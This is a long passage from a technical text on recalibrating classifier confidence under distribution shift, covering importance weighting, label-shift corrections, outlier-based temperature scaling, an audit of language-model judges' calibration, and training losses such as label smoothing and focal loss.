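The two-worlds argument allows equally for a world where every answer on new inputs is right and one where every answer is wrong. People often know enough about the shift to favour one over the other. For example, blurring a photograph of a dog does not turn it into a photograph of a cat, and a new scanner does not turn a tumour into healthy tissue. This knowledge is an assumption about the shift, so using it does not contradict the theorems. Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation to new domains clearly works in practice, and call for assumptions that an expert in the field could judge for a particular task.

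Some methods work well even though no one has stated the assumption that would justify them. Garg and colleagues' accuracy estimator was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of synthetic and natural shifts, although their corollary implies it must fail on other shifts.

Some methods can still do better than others on the shifts that occur, despite these theorems. On the corrupted photographs of the 2019 benchmark, deep ensembles had a much lower ECE than single networks. A poor method can also have an ECE above 1/2, because the bound of 1/2 applies only to the best possible worst case. Under heavy sensor noise, the average ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite images was well above 1/2.

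## Recalibrating with unlabelled data from the new distribution

A hospital with a new scanner soon has thousands of images, but confirmed diagnoses may take months. The hospital can't measure the classifier's accuracy from the images alone, so using them for calibration requires an assumption about the shift. If it assumes covariate shift, it can use the images to identify which old labelled examples most resemble the new data. Importance weighting then gives those examples more influence on the fitted temperature.

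### Importance weighting step by step

Covariate shift leaves the label probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged, so the average loss on source and target differs only because some inputs become more or less frequent. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss on one example, for instance its NLL at temperature $T$. Multiplying and dividing by $p_S(x)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell]$$

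The target loss therefore equals the source loss weighted by the density ratio $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so the same temperature minimises both. This equality requires the target support to lie inside the source support. If 30% of target inputs lie outside it, the weighted sum omits them, and the temperature is fitted only to the other 70%.

The density ratio is unknown, but a second classifier can estimate it:

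1. Set aside labelled source examples for calibration and collect unlabelled target inputs.
2. Train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. Let $g(x)$ be its probability that $x$ comes from the source.
3. Turn that probability into a weight. By Bayes' rule, a perfect discriminator outputs $p_S(x)/(p_S(x)+p_T(x))$, so $w(x) = (1-g(x))/g(x)$.
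4. Find the $T$ that minimises the NLL on the labelled source examples, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.
5. Divide the logits of target inputs by that $T$.

The earlier two-class network gave every image a confidence of 0.8 but was right on all of group A and only 60% of group B. The groups are equally common in the source. If B makes up 75% of the target, a perfect discriminator outputs 0.67 for A and 0.40 for B, which gives weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The weighted accuracy is 0.70, and the weighted fit gives $T = 1.64$, which lowers every confidence to 0.70. The network is now calibrated on this target, although its confidence is still too high on B and too low on A.

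The discriminator needs calibration too. If the correct $g(x)$ is 0.02 and the discriminator outputs 0.01, the weight is 99 instead of 49. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) therefore applies temperature scaling to the discriminator as well.

### What unequal weights cost

Unequal weights make the labelled sample less informative. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same sampling error:

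$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 990 of 1,000 source examples have weight 0.5, and the other ten, which look like typical target data, have weight 50.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 25,750, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/25,750, or about 39. The ten heavily weighted examples carry just over half of the total weight, and misclassifying one more of them would lower the weighted accuracy by about five percentage points.

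Developers can limit this by capping the weights or raising them to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the effective sample size in the example rises to 595. But the ten examples' share of the weight falls from 50% to 9%, so the fit moves back towards the source distribution.

Gupta and colleagues extend their guarantee for histogram binning to covariate shift. Weighting makes this possible because the weighted share of correct predictions in a bin estimates the target accuracy there. Even with exact weights, the estimate can be imprecise. For a given set of inputs, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error from random labels, with 95% probability, at about 0.04 when a bin holds 1,000 equally weighted examples and at about 0.22 when its effective sample size is 39.

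Estimating the weights adds another error. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the squared calibration error that includes the discriminator's mean squared error multiplied by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. If $U$ is 10 and the discriminator's probabilities are typically off by only 0.01, this term is about 1.5. The squared calibration error can never exceed 2, so the bound guarantees very little.

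### What the 2020 experiments found

Pampari and Ermon first tested weighting with exact weights. They built two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 and changed the class ratio between source and target, in one case from 1:4 to 4:1. They call this covariate shift, but changing the class ratio is label shift. It is also covariate shift if each image has only one possible label. On the 4:1 target, ECE was 0.124 after ordinary temperature scaling and 0.030 after weighted scaling, which was close to the 0.027 from a temperature fitted with target labels. When they added enough noise to the weights, weighted calibration became worse than no calibration.

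They then estimated the weights on Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and ordinary photographs. The table gives average ECE over the 12 pairs of source and target styles. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the network's outputs, so it has more parameters than temperature scaling.

| Correction | Source labels, unweighted | Source labels, weighted | Target labels |
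|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| Platt scaling | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

Without correction, the average was 0.103. Weighting improved Platt scaling but made no difference to temperature scaling on average, helping on six pairs and hurting on six.

Park and colleagues tried to increase the overlap between source and target. They trained an extra feature layer to make the two hard to tell apart, then estimated the weights from the new features. Later papers call this method CPCS. The table shows the ECE for some of their tests. USPS is another collection of handwritten digits, and the last row uses pictures of office objects.

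| Source → target | No scaling | Temperature scaling | Weighted scaling | CPCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR camera → Amazon | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weighting alone was much better than ordinary scaling on the first pair but worse on two others. CPCS was also unstable. On MNIST → SVHN, its ECE had a standard deviation of 0.056 over ten runs on the same data. Park and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which varied greatly from run to run.

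In the last row, ordinary scaling nearly doubled the ECE, and weighting barely helped. The network was right on only 30% of the Amazon pictures, so its average confidence after scaling must have been about 0.96. This is probably because the network made few or no errors on the 74 camera images in the calibration set. If there are no errors, fitting pushes the temperature towards zero whatever the weights are.

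In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) studied networks already trained with unlabelled target inputs. This adaptation raised accuracy on the target but also raised ECE. Their correction, TransCal, chooses the temperature that minimises a weighted estimate of ECE, and chooses the power $\lambda$ at the same time. It also reduces sampling noise with control variates, which are quantities with a known average. For example, the weights should average 1, so TransCal adjusts the estimate if their sample average is higher.

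The table shows average ECE on Office-Home for three ways of adapting the network.

| Adaptation method | No scaling | Temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Temperature fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN, nine pairs | 0.268 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| MDD, six pairs | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.116 | 0.061 |
| MCD, six pairs | 0.284 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.120 | 0.057 |

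TransCal closed a third to a half of the gap between a temperature fitted on the source and one fitted with target labels. CPCS was no better than ordinary temperature scaling. TransCal's choice of $\lambda$ is doubtful, because the value that gives the lowest estimated error need not give the most accurate estimate. Calibration error before scaling also depended heavily on the training details. Pampari and Ermon used CDAN on the same nine pairs, and their unscaled ECE was only 0.106.

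*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports lower calibration error on real and simulated covariate shifts. In one simulation, the source and target inputs fill squares of equal size, and 36% of the target square lies outside the source square. By the earlier argument about missing support, no method can guarantee an ECE below 0.18 in this setting. The new method still improved calibration, presumably because the labels follow the same pattern beyond the source square.

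Unlabelled inputs can also be used directly in training. Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020), in *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, trained networks to be less certain where target inputs are common and labelled source examples are rare. They applied this to predicting deaths from prostate cancer in countries with no available labels. The method raises uncertainty on unfamiliar patients, but it does not measure how much uncertainty is needed to match the network's accuracy on the target data.

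### Label shift

Under label shift, the weight $v_k = p_T(y=k)/p_S(y=k)$ depends on the class instead of the input. Weighting each source example by the $v_k$ of its label gives the target loss if every target class also occurs in the source distribution. There are only $K$ weights, so they are usually easier to estimate than a density ratio over all possible images.

One approach uses the classifier's error rates, which label shift leaves unchanged within each class. In the earlier example of an epidemic, the share of infected patients rose from 2% to 10%. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of infected patients and 5% of healthy ones. It will then be positive for 13.5% of the new patients, and solving

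$$0.135 = 0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)$$

gives the correct infected share, $\pi = 0.10$. The class weights are $0.10/0.02 = 5$ for infected patients and $0.90/0.98 = 0.92$ for healthy ones. With more classes, the same idea requires inverting a confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. The classifier need not be calibrated, but if it barely separates the classes, small sampling errors cause large errors in the weights. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, points out that statisticians of class proportions had this correction ten years before machine-learning researchers rediscovered it in 2018.

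The other main approach, expectation maximisation (EM), dates from 2002. It starts with the source class frequencies, adjusts each target input's predicted probabilities to match them, and averages the adjusted probabilities to get new frequencies. It repeats the last two steps until the frequencies stop changing. EM assumes the classifier was calibrated on the source, so some versions apply a form of temperature scaling first.

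Once the weights are known, a developer can multiply each predicted probability by its class weight and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In the epidemic example, this calculation turns 0.2 into 0.58. Unlike temperature scaling, the adjustment can change the predicted class.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, use the same weights to estimate calibration error on the target. For each bin of similar predictions, they estimate the frequency of class $k$ as

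$$\frac{v_k \times \text{share of source examples that are in the bin and have label } k}{\text{share of target inputs in the bin}}$$

The denominator can be estimated without labels. Suppose 1% of source patients have a predicted probability near 0.2, and a fifth of those patients are infected. If 1.73% of target patients fall in that bin, the estimated infection rate is $5 \times 0.002 / 0.0173 = 0.58$, so the predictions there are too low by 0.38.

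Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimator on image collections with unequal class sizes, and on tumour slides, reviews and wildlife photographs. Its estimates were closer to the true error when the researchers supplied the exact class weights, so part of the inaccuracy came from errors in the weights. According to Moreo, a later method, LasCal, chooses the temperature that minimises an estimate of this kind.

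### An audit of language-model judges

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, September 2026) tested several of these corrections in a setting where neither kind of shift is guaranteed. The audit covered 13 judges, which are language models that assess another model's answers, in this case by stating a probability that each answer is correct. The judges were tested on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation.

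Afrin and Shihab fitted each correction on 24 items from a source task and tested it on 24 items from a different target task. Another 16 items from the target task supplied either unlabelled inputs or labels. The table covers all 448 combinations of judge, source task and target task for the eight main judges. The average Brier score before correction was 0.414.

| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
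|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Source labels | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | Labels from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | Source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Weighted Platt scaling | Source labels, target inputs | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with EM | Source labels, target inputs | +0.023 | 49% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |

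Importance weighting made no difference on the real tasks, although the implementation worked in a simulated covariate shift, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as exact weights did. On the real tasks, the discriminator separated source texts from target texts perfectly, and the weights were almost equal after capping and normalisation. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, probably because all the source texts looked equally unlike the target, so the high value is not the good sign it would normally be.

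Afrin and Shihab conclude that the tasks barely overlap when described by the words in their questions. This is plausible for mathematics and programming. But the discriminator learned from only 40 texts, far fewer than the number of possible words, and the weights were computed on texts it had trained on. It might have separated two samples from the same task almost as well.

EM improved the Brier score under simulated label shift but worsened it on average across the real tasks, so a change in the share of correct answers does not explain the differences between those tasks.

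The abstract compares temperature scaling using target labels, where 9% of cases worsened, with Platt scaling using source labels, where 34% did. These differ in both method and data. For temperature scaling alone, using the 16 target labels reduced the share from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. The reduction for Platt scaling was larger, from 34% to 12%.

Target labels mattered more for stronger judges. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on source labels raised the average Brier score by 0.018, while 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial model in the audit, source labels raised the score by 0.052 and target labels lowered it by the same amount.

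The audit also tested whether a change in accuracy between tasks predicts that a correction will fail. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring the change also requires target labels, which are better used to fit a temperature.

### How far a few target labels go

The 1,000 weighted source labels in the earlier example had an effective sample size of 39. About 39 labelled target examples would give the same sampling error and would not require estimating a density ratio or assuming covariate shift. When source and target differ this much, labelling a few dozen target examples is usually safer.

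Recalibrating with a larger target sample can remove most of the error that a single temperature can correct. It did so on the white blood cell images and in Pampari and Ermon's Office-Home experiments, which used 30% of the target data for fitting.

$T$ still needs a lower limit when the sample is very small. A classifier with 90% accuracy has a 19% chance of getting all 16 examples right in a sample of that size, and with no errors the fitted temperature falls toward zero.

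### Adapting the network during use

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled target inputs to change the network while it is in use. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts only the parameters of the normalisation layers to minimise the entropy of the predictions. The aim is higher accuracy, but the objective also directly favours confident predictions. Doubling all the logits, for example, lowers the entropy of almost any prediction without changing the predicted class, so minimising entropy can make an overconfident network more overconfident.

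*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that adapting with Tent tripled the calibration error on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. The error rose steadily even though the type of noise stayed the same.

The problem also affects models that classify images by comparing them with written prompts. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt for each image by minimising entropy over several altered copies of it. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, find that this causes overconfidence. They also note that the final prediction's confidence is hard to control because the entropy is computed on the altered copies, while the prediction uses the original image. Their replacement objective matches the prediction for the original image to a distribution derived from the copies, and they report better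 calibration and high accuracy.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists SHOT as one of several safeguards for entropy minimisation. SHOT makes each prediction confident while keeping the average prediction spread over the classes. This discourages the network from giving every input the same answer, but it does not prevent overconfidence. A network can meet both goals perfectly by being certain of every answer and predicting each class equally often, regardless of its accuracy.

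*Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) replaces entropy with an energy function, a score of how well an input fits the model as a whole. The gradient of this objective lacks the factor that amplifies confidence under entropy minimisation. In the reported experiments, calibration error fell as adaptation went on.

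## Recalibrating without any data from the new distribution

A developer often has to choose the temperature before any target inputs are available, even unlabelled ones. Researchers have instead used noisy copies of the calibration images, labelled data from several other domains, each input's distance from the training data, and images unrelated to the task. None of these substitutes can establish what the real shift will be, so each helps only if the shift resembles it in some relevant way.

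### Noisy copies of the calibration images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, fitted the temperature to images that they had damaged on purpose:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean calibration images, and mark ten evenly spaced levels from there down to chance.
2. For each level, add random noise to every pixel and adjust its strength until the accuracy reaches that level.
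3. Pool the ten copies, keep the original labels, and fit the temperature as usual.

This procedure assumes a particular severity of shift. For an ImageNet network with 75% accuracy, the pooled accuracy is about 38%, so the temperature suits a shift that halves accuracy.

The table gives average ECE on other kinds of damage, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10 and blur and fog for ImageNet.

| Data | Network | No scaling | Temperature from clean images | Temperature from noisy images |
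|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 |

Recalibrating on the noisy images lowered ECE for all four CIFAR-10 networks and five of the seven ImageNet ones, but doubled it for VGG19 on ImageNet. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. Tomani and colleagues computed each ECE after pooling images with ten levels of damage, so underconfidence on mildly damaged images could offset overconfidence on severely damaged ones.

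The temperature fitted to noisy images raised ECE on clean ImageNet images to about the level of the unscaled network. Isotonic regression fitted to the same noisy images did not cause this increase. Tomani and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexibility of isotonic regression.

### Labelled data from several places

Suppose 20 hospitals share labelled scans and a 21st starts using the classifier. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use the differences between the known sites, or domains, to predict a temperature for each new input:

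1. Fit a separate temperature $\hat T_k$ on each domain $k$.
2. Take the feature vector $\phi(x)$ that enters the network's last layer for every calibration example, and pair it with the temperature of its domain.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new input, use $T(x) = \theta \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\theta$ holds the regression weights.

The last step does not require knowing the input's domain. The table shows the average ECE on domains that Yu and colleagues left out of the calibration set. RxRx1, part of WILDS, contains microscope images of cells from different experiments, and GLDv2 contains landmark photographs grouped by contributor.

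| Data | Network | No scaling | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| RxRx1 | ResNeXt-50 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.051 |
| GLDv2 | ResNet-50 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The ImageNet-C test was relatively easy because the calibration set included clean images and severities 1 and 5, and the test used the severities in between. RxRx1 was more demanding, with four experiments for calibration and 14 others for testing, yet it showed the largest gain.

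Yu and colleagues also bound the error on a new domain, measured as the distance from the best correction for that domain. The bound is the sum of the average error on the known domains, half the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of known ones, a sampling term, and a term for how well any single correction can serve both the known and new domains. The last term depends on labels from the new domain, so a developer can't compute the bound in advance. The method also needs several labelled domains that resemble the future shift, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider highly impractical.

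### Distance from the training data

Density-aware calibration needs only the usual calibration set and the training data. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, raise the temperature for inputs whose features lie far from those of the training images:

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0 \text{ for every layer } l$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance in layer $l$ between the features of $x$ and those of its $k$-th nearest training image, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. The weights minimise the squared error between probabilities and labels on the calibration set. Because the layer weights can't be negative, a greater distance never lowers the temperature.

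For example, if there is a single layer with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$, a familiar image at distance 0.3 gets a temperature of 1.6, and an unfamiliar one at distance 0.8 gets 2.6. If both have a two-class margin of 4, their originally equal confidences become 0.92 and 0.82.

Tomani and colleagues combined the method with five post-hoc calibrators on 12 networks and averaged ECE over clean and corrupted images. Adding the distances lowered ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations. With temperature scaling, ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.065 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, but stayed at 0.088 for DenseNet121 on the same data. In the one exception, it rose from 0.110 to 0.150. Calibration on clean images hardly changed.

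The method works only if distance from the training data relates to lost accuracy in the same way after the shift, although Tomani and colleagues say that it makes no assumptions about the shifted data. Its weights come entirely from source images, most of which lie fairly close to the training data, so for distant inputs the formula extrapolates linearly beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

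In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) model the last-layer features of each class as a cluster and measure an input's familiarity by its likelihood under each cluster. A small network turns these likelihoods into a temperature. They train this network on held-out examples because the classifier makes too few errors on its original training set to keep the temperature from falling towards zero.

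### Logit energy and unrelated images

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, base the temperature on the energy of the logits:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Energy contains information that the softmax discards. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Kim and Kwon found that energy tended to rise as CIFAR-10 images became more corrupted and accuracy fell. Their temperature is

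$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 f_{\text{right}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 f_{\text{wrong}}(F(x))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature. The function $f_{\text{right}}$ is a normal density fitted to the energies of correctly classified calibration examples, and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ is one fitted to the energies of the errors and of some unrelated outlier data. With positive $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, an energy typical of right answers lowers the temperature, and one typical of errors raises it.

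Both densities approach zero at energies far outside the calibration range, so the temperature returns to $T_0$ there. The formula therefore gives no protection in the limit that Hein and colleagues studied, where the logits grow without bound.

Kim and Kwon used photographs of house numbers as outliers for the CIFAR datasets and photographs of textures for ImageNet. They added 100 outliers to the 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-10, 400 to the 5,000 for CIFAR-100, and 3,500 to the 12,500 for ImageNet. The table gives the ECE of a DenseNet201, averaged over clean and corrupted images.

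| Data | No scaling | Temperature scaling | Energy, no outliers | Energy with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.228 | 0.112 | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| ImageNet | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

On ImageNet, the energy method without outliers had the same ECE as temperature scaling, so the whole gain there depended on the outliers. With outliers, the energy method had an ECE of 0.152 on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, compared with 0.244 for temperature scaling. But only the energy method used outliers, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gain came from the energy formula.

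### How outliers raise the temperature

A picture of tree bark has no correct class in a set of chest X-ray diagnoses. To include such pictures in ordinary temperature scaling, Roschewitz and colleagues label each one with a probability of $1/K$ for every class. With $\beta = 1/T$ and $\bar z$ for the plain average of the $K$ logits, the NLL on an outlier and its derivative are

$$\ell(\beta) = -\beta \bar z + \log \sum_{k} e^{\beta z_k}, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\beta} = \sum_k p_k z_k - \bar z$$

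The softmax gives more probability to larger logits, so the expected logit $\sum_k p_k z_k$ exceeds the plain average unless all the logits are equal. The derivative is then positive at every finite temperature, so raising $T$ always lowers the loss on an outlier. The source examples prevent $T$ from rising without limit. Outliers on which the network is very confident raise $T$ the most, while those with nearly equal logits have almost no effect.

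For the energy method, Roschewitz and colleagues give each outlier a label of zero for every class and use squared error. This amounts to the same thing, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so

$$\sum_k \left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2 = \sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac{1}{K}$$

The two labels give losses that differ only by a constant, and both favour equal probabilities.

The two-class network with a source margin of 4 and an accuracy of 0.90 had a fitted temperature of 1.82. Suppose a developer adds one outlier for every ten calibration images, also with a margin of 4. Each outlier counts as half right, so the fit now matches confidence to an average of 0.864 instead of 0.90, which gives $T = 2.17$:

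| Calibration set | Temperature | Source gap | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 1.82 | 0 | +0.14 |
| Source images and outliers | 2.17 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The outliers improve calibration on the target by making the network underconfident on the source. When source and target inputs are mixed, the average absolute gap falls only if about half or more of the inputs come from the target.

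### The comparison on natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether the energy formula or the outliers caused the improvement. They added the same texture photographs to the calibration sets of several methods and also ran the energy method without them. The methods with textures were the best calibrated on shifted data in all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score, regardless of the training loss. Differences among the methods with textures were not significant, and plain temperature scaling was the most consistent across datasets.

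The outliers did not need to resemble the task. Texture photographs helped with both the animal pictures of Living17, which are fairly similar to them, and mammograms, which are very different.

The best number of outliers varied by dataset. Roschewitz and colleagues chose a number equal to about 10% of the calibration set's size because, for most methods and datasets, no other number they tried improved calibration on either source or shifted data without worsening it on the other. They relied on results from shifted data, which a developer wouldn't have, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated.

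Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in-distribution. This trade-off appeared in five of the eight tasks: Living17, Entity30, and the chest X-rays, eye images and tissue slides. It was clearest for methods that used outliers, some of which had a much higher ECE on source data than the same methods without outliers.

Density-aware calibration substantially improved calibration on mammograms from new scanners, made it worse on tissue slides when combined with the energy method, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays. In Kim and Kwon's earlier results on corrupted images, adding density-aware calibration to the energy method lowered ECE from 0.119 to 0.090 on CIFAR-100-C but raised it from 0.060 to 0.078 on CIFAR-10-C.

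### Detecting shift or lowering every confidence

An input-dependent temperature could lower confidence on shifted inputs without changing it on familiar ones. Temperature scaling with outliers uses the same temperature for every input, so its gains under shift must come from raising that temperature. Its worse in-distribution calibration is to be expected, because the higher temperature also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

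There is little sign that the energy method reaches a better compromise between source and shifted data, as it should if it also detected natural shifts. Among classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, temperature scaling with textures had the best average of source and shifted calibration in six of the eight tasks. The lack of a significant difference between methods is weaker evidence, because the test corrected for comparisons among dozens of combinations of loss and calibrator and could have missed a moderate difference.

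Methods fitted only to source data are more informative, because making the network underconfident on the source would increase the loss being minimized. Density-aware calibration lowered ECE on corrupted images with almost no increase on clean ones, and the energy method without outliers beat temperature scaling on both CIFAR datasets. These results suggest that features and logits carry a usable signal of synthetic corruption, but the ImageNet result and the mixed results on natural shifts suggest that this signal is less dependable elsewhere.

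The RxRx1 result is the best evidence that a temperature can adapt to a natural change. Both methods used the same labelled data from four experiments and differed only in whether the temperature varied between inputs. Varying it reduced ECE from 0.118 to 0.051 on new experiments and from 0.094 to 0.031 on held-out images from the original four, so there was no trade-off. However, the regression had labelled examples of how the best temperature changed from one experiment to another, which texture photographs do not provide.

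Lowering every confidence also assumes that the network will be overconfident after the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles, which were already better calibrated under shift than single networks.

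## Label smoothing, focal loss and other training losses

Adding unrelated outlier data to the calibration set lowers every confidence after training, and changing the training loss can have much the same effect during training. Label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss and mixup all weaken or remove the tendency of ordinary cross-entropy to keep enlarging a network's logits, and none of them needs target data.

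### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a small share $\lambda$ of the label's probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. If $y$ is the labelled class, the target and the loss are

$$t_k = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\lambda}{K}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k} t_k \log p_k$$

For a fixed target, this loss is lowest when $p = t$. The labelled class then has probability $1-\lambda+\lambda/K$ and every other class has $\lambda/K$. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the best gap is

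$$\log\frac{1-\lambda+\lambda/K}{\lambda/K} = \log\left(1+\frac{K(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}\right)$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.05$, the gap is 5.25 and the confidence is 0.955. With ordinary labels the best gap is infinite.

The loss also equals ordinary cross-entropy plus $\lambda(z_y - \bar z)$, where $z_y$ is the labelled class's logit and $\bar z$ is the average of the logits. The extra term is a penalty proportional to the gap between them. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) similarly describes the method as a soft penalty that pushes the logits towards equality.

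If class $k$ occurs with probability $\eta_k$ for some input, label smoothing with weight $\lambda$ over $K$ classes makes the loss lowest when the model outputs $(1-\lambda)\eta_k + \lambda/K$ instead of $\eta_k$. With two classes and $\lambda = 0.05$, the best output for a true probability of 0.8 is 0.785.

### Entropy regularisation

Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the prediction's entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ from the cross-entropy:

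$$L = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p)$$

At the minimum, the other classes share the remaining probability equally. Let $d$ be the labelled class's logit minus the logit shared by the other classes. The derivative of the loss with respect to $p_y$ is $-1/p_y + \alpha d$, so the loss is lowest when $p_y\, d = 1/\alpha$.

With ten classes and the common setting $\alpha = 0.1$, the logit gap is 10.0 and the confidence is 0.9996. The penalty therefore stops the logits from growing without bound but barely limits confidence. It has more effect when combined with label smoothing. Label smoothing no longer pushes confidence up once it reaches 0.955, so the entropy term lowers the confidence that minimizes the loss to 0.921.

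### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 3$, an example whose true class already has probability 0.9 counts for a thousandth of its usual loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, relate this to entropy regularisation with a bound. For a general target $t$ and $\gamma \ge 1$:

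1. Bernoulli's inequality gives $(1-p_k)^\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma p_k$.
2. Multiplying by $-t_k \log p_k$, which is never negative, and summing over the classes gives $L \ge -\sum_k t_k \log p_k + \gamma \sum_k t_k\, p_k \log p_k$.
3. Since $t_k \le 1$ and $p_k \log p_k \le 0$, replacing $t_k$ with 1 in the last sum can only lower the right-hand side. Therefore

$$L \;\ge\; \underbrace{-\sum_k t_k \log p_k}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;-\; \gamma H(p)$$

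The bound is loose. With ten classes, a one-hot label and $\gamma = 3$, the right-hand side is lowest at a confidence of 0.27, but focal loss itself is lowest at 1. So focal loss does not limit confidence when every label is certain.

The gradient is a better explanation of why confidence stays lower in practice. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient on the last layer's weights equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

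$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true class. With $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 1.29 at $p = 0.1$, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Training therefore almost stops enlarging the logits once the true class reaches 0.9. In their experiments, the last layer's weights ended up smaller with focal loss than with cross-entropy.

The same factor shows why the minimiser is not the true probability. If class $k$ occurs with probability $\eta_k$, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $p_k$ is $-\eta_k\, g(p_k)/p_k$. At the minimum this must be equal for all classes, because the probabilities have a fixed sum, so

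$$\eta_k = \frac{p_k/g(p_k)}{\sum_j p_j/g(p_j)}$$

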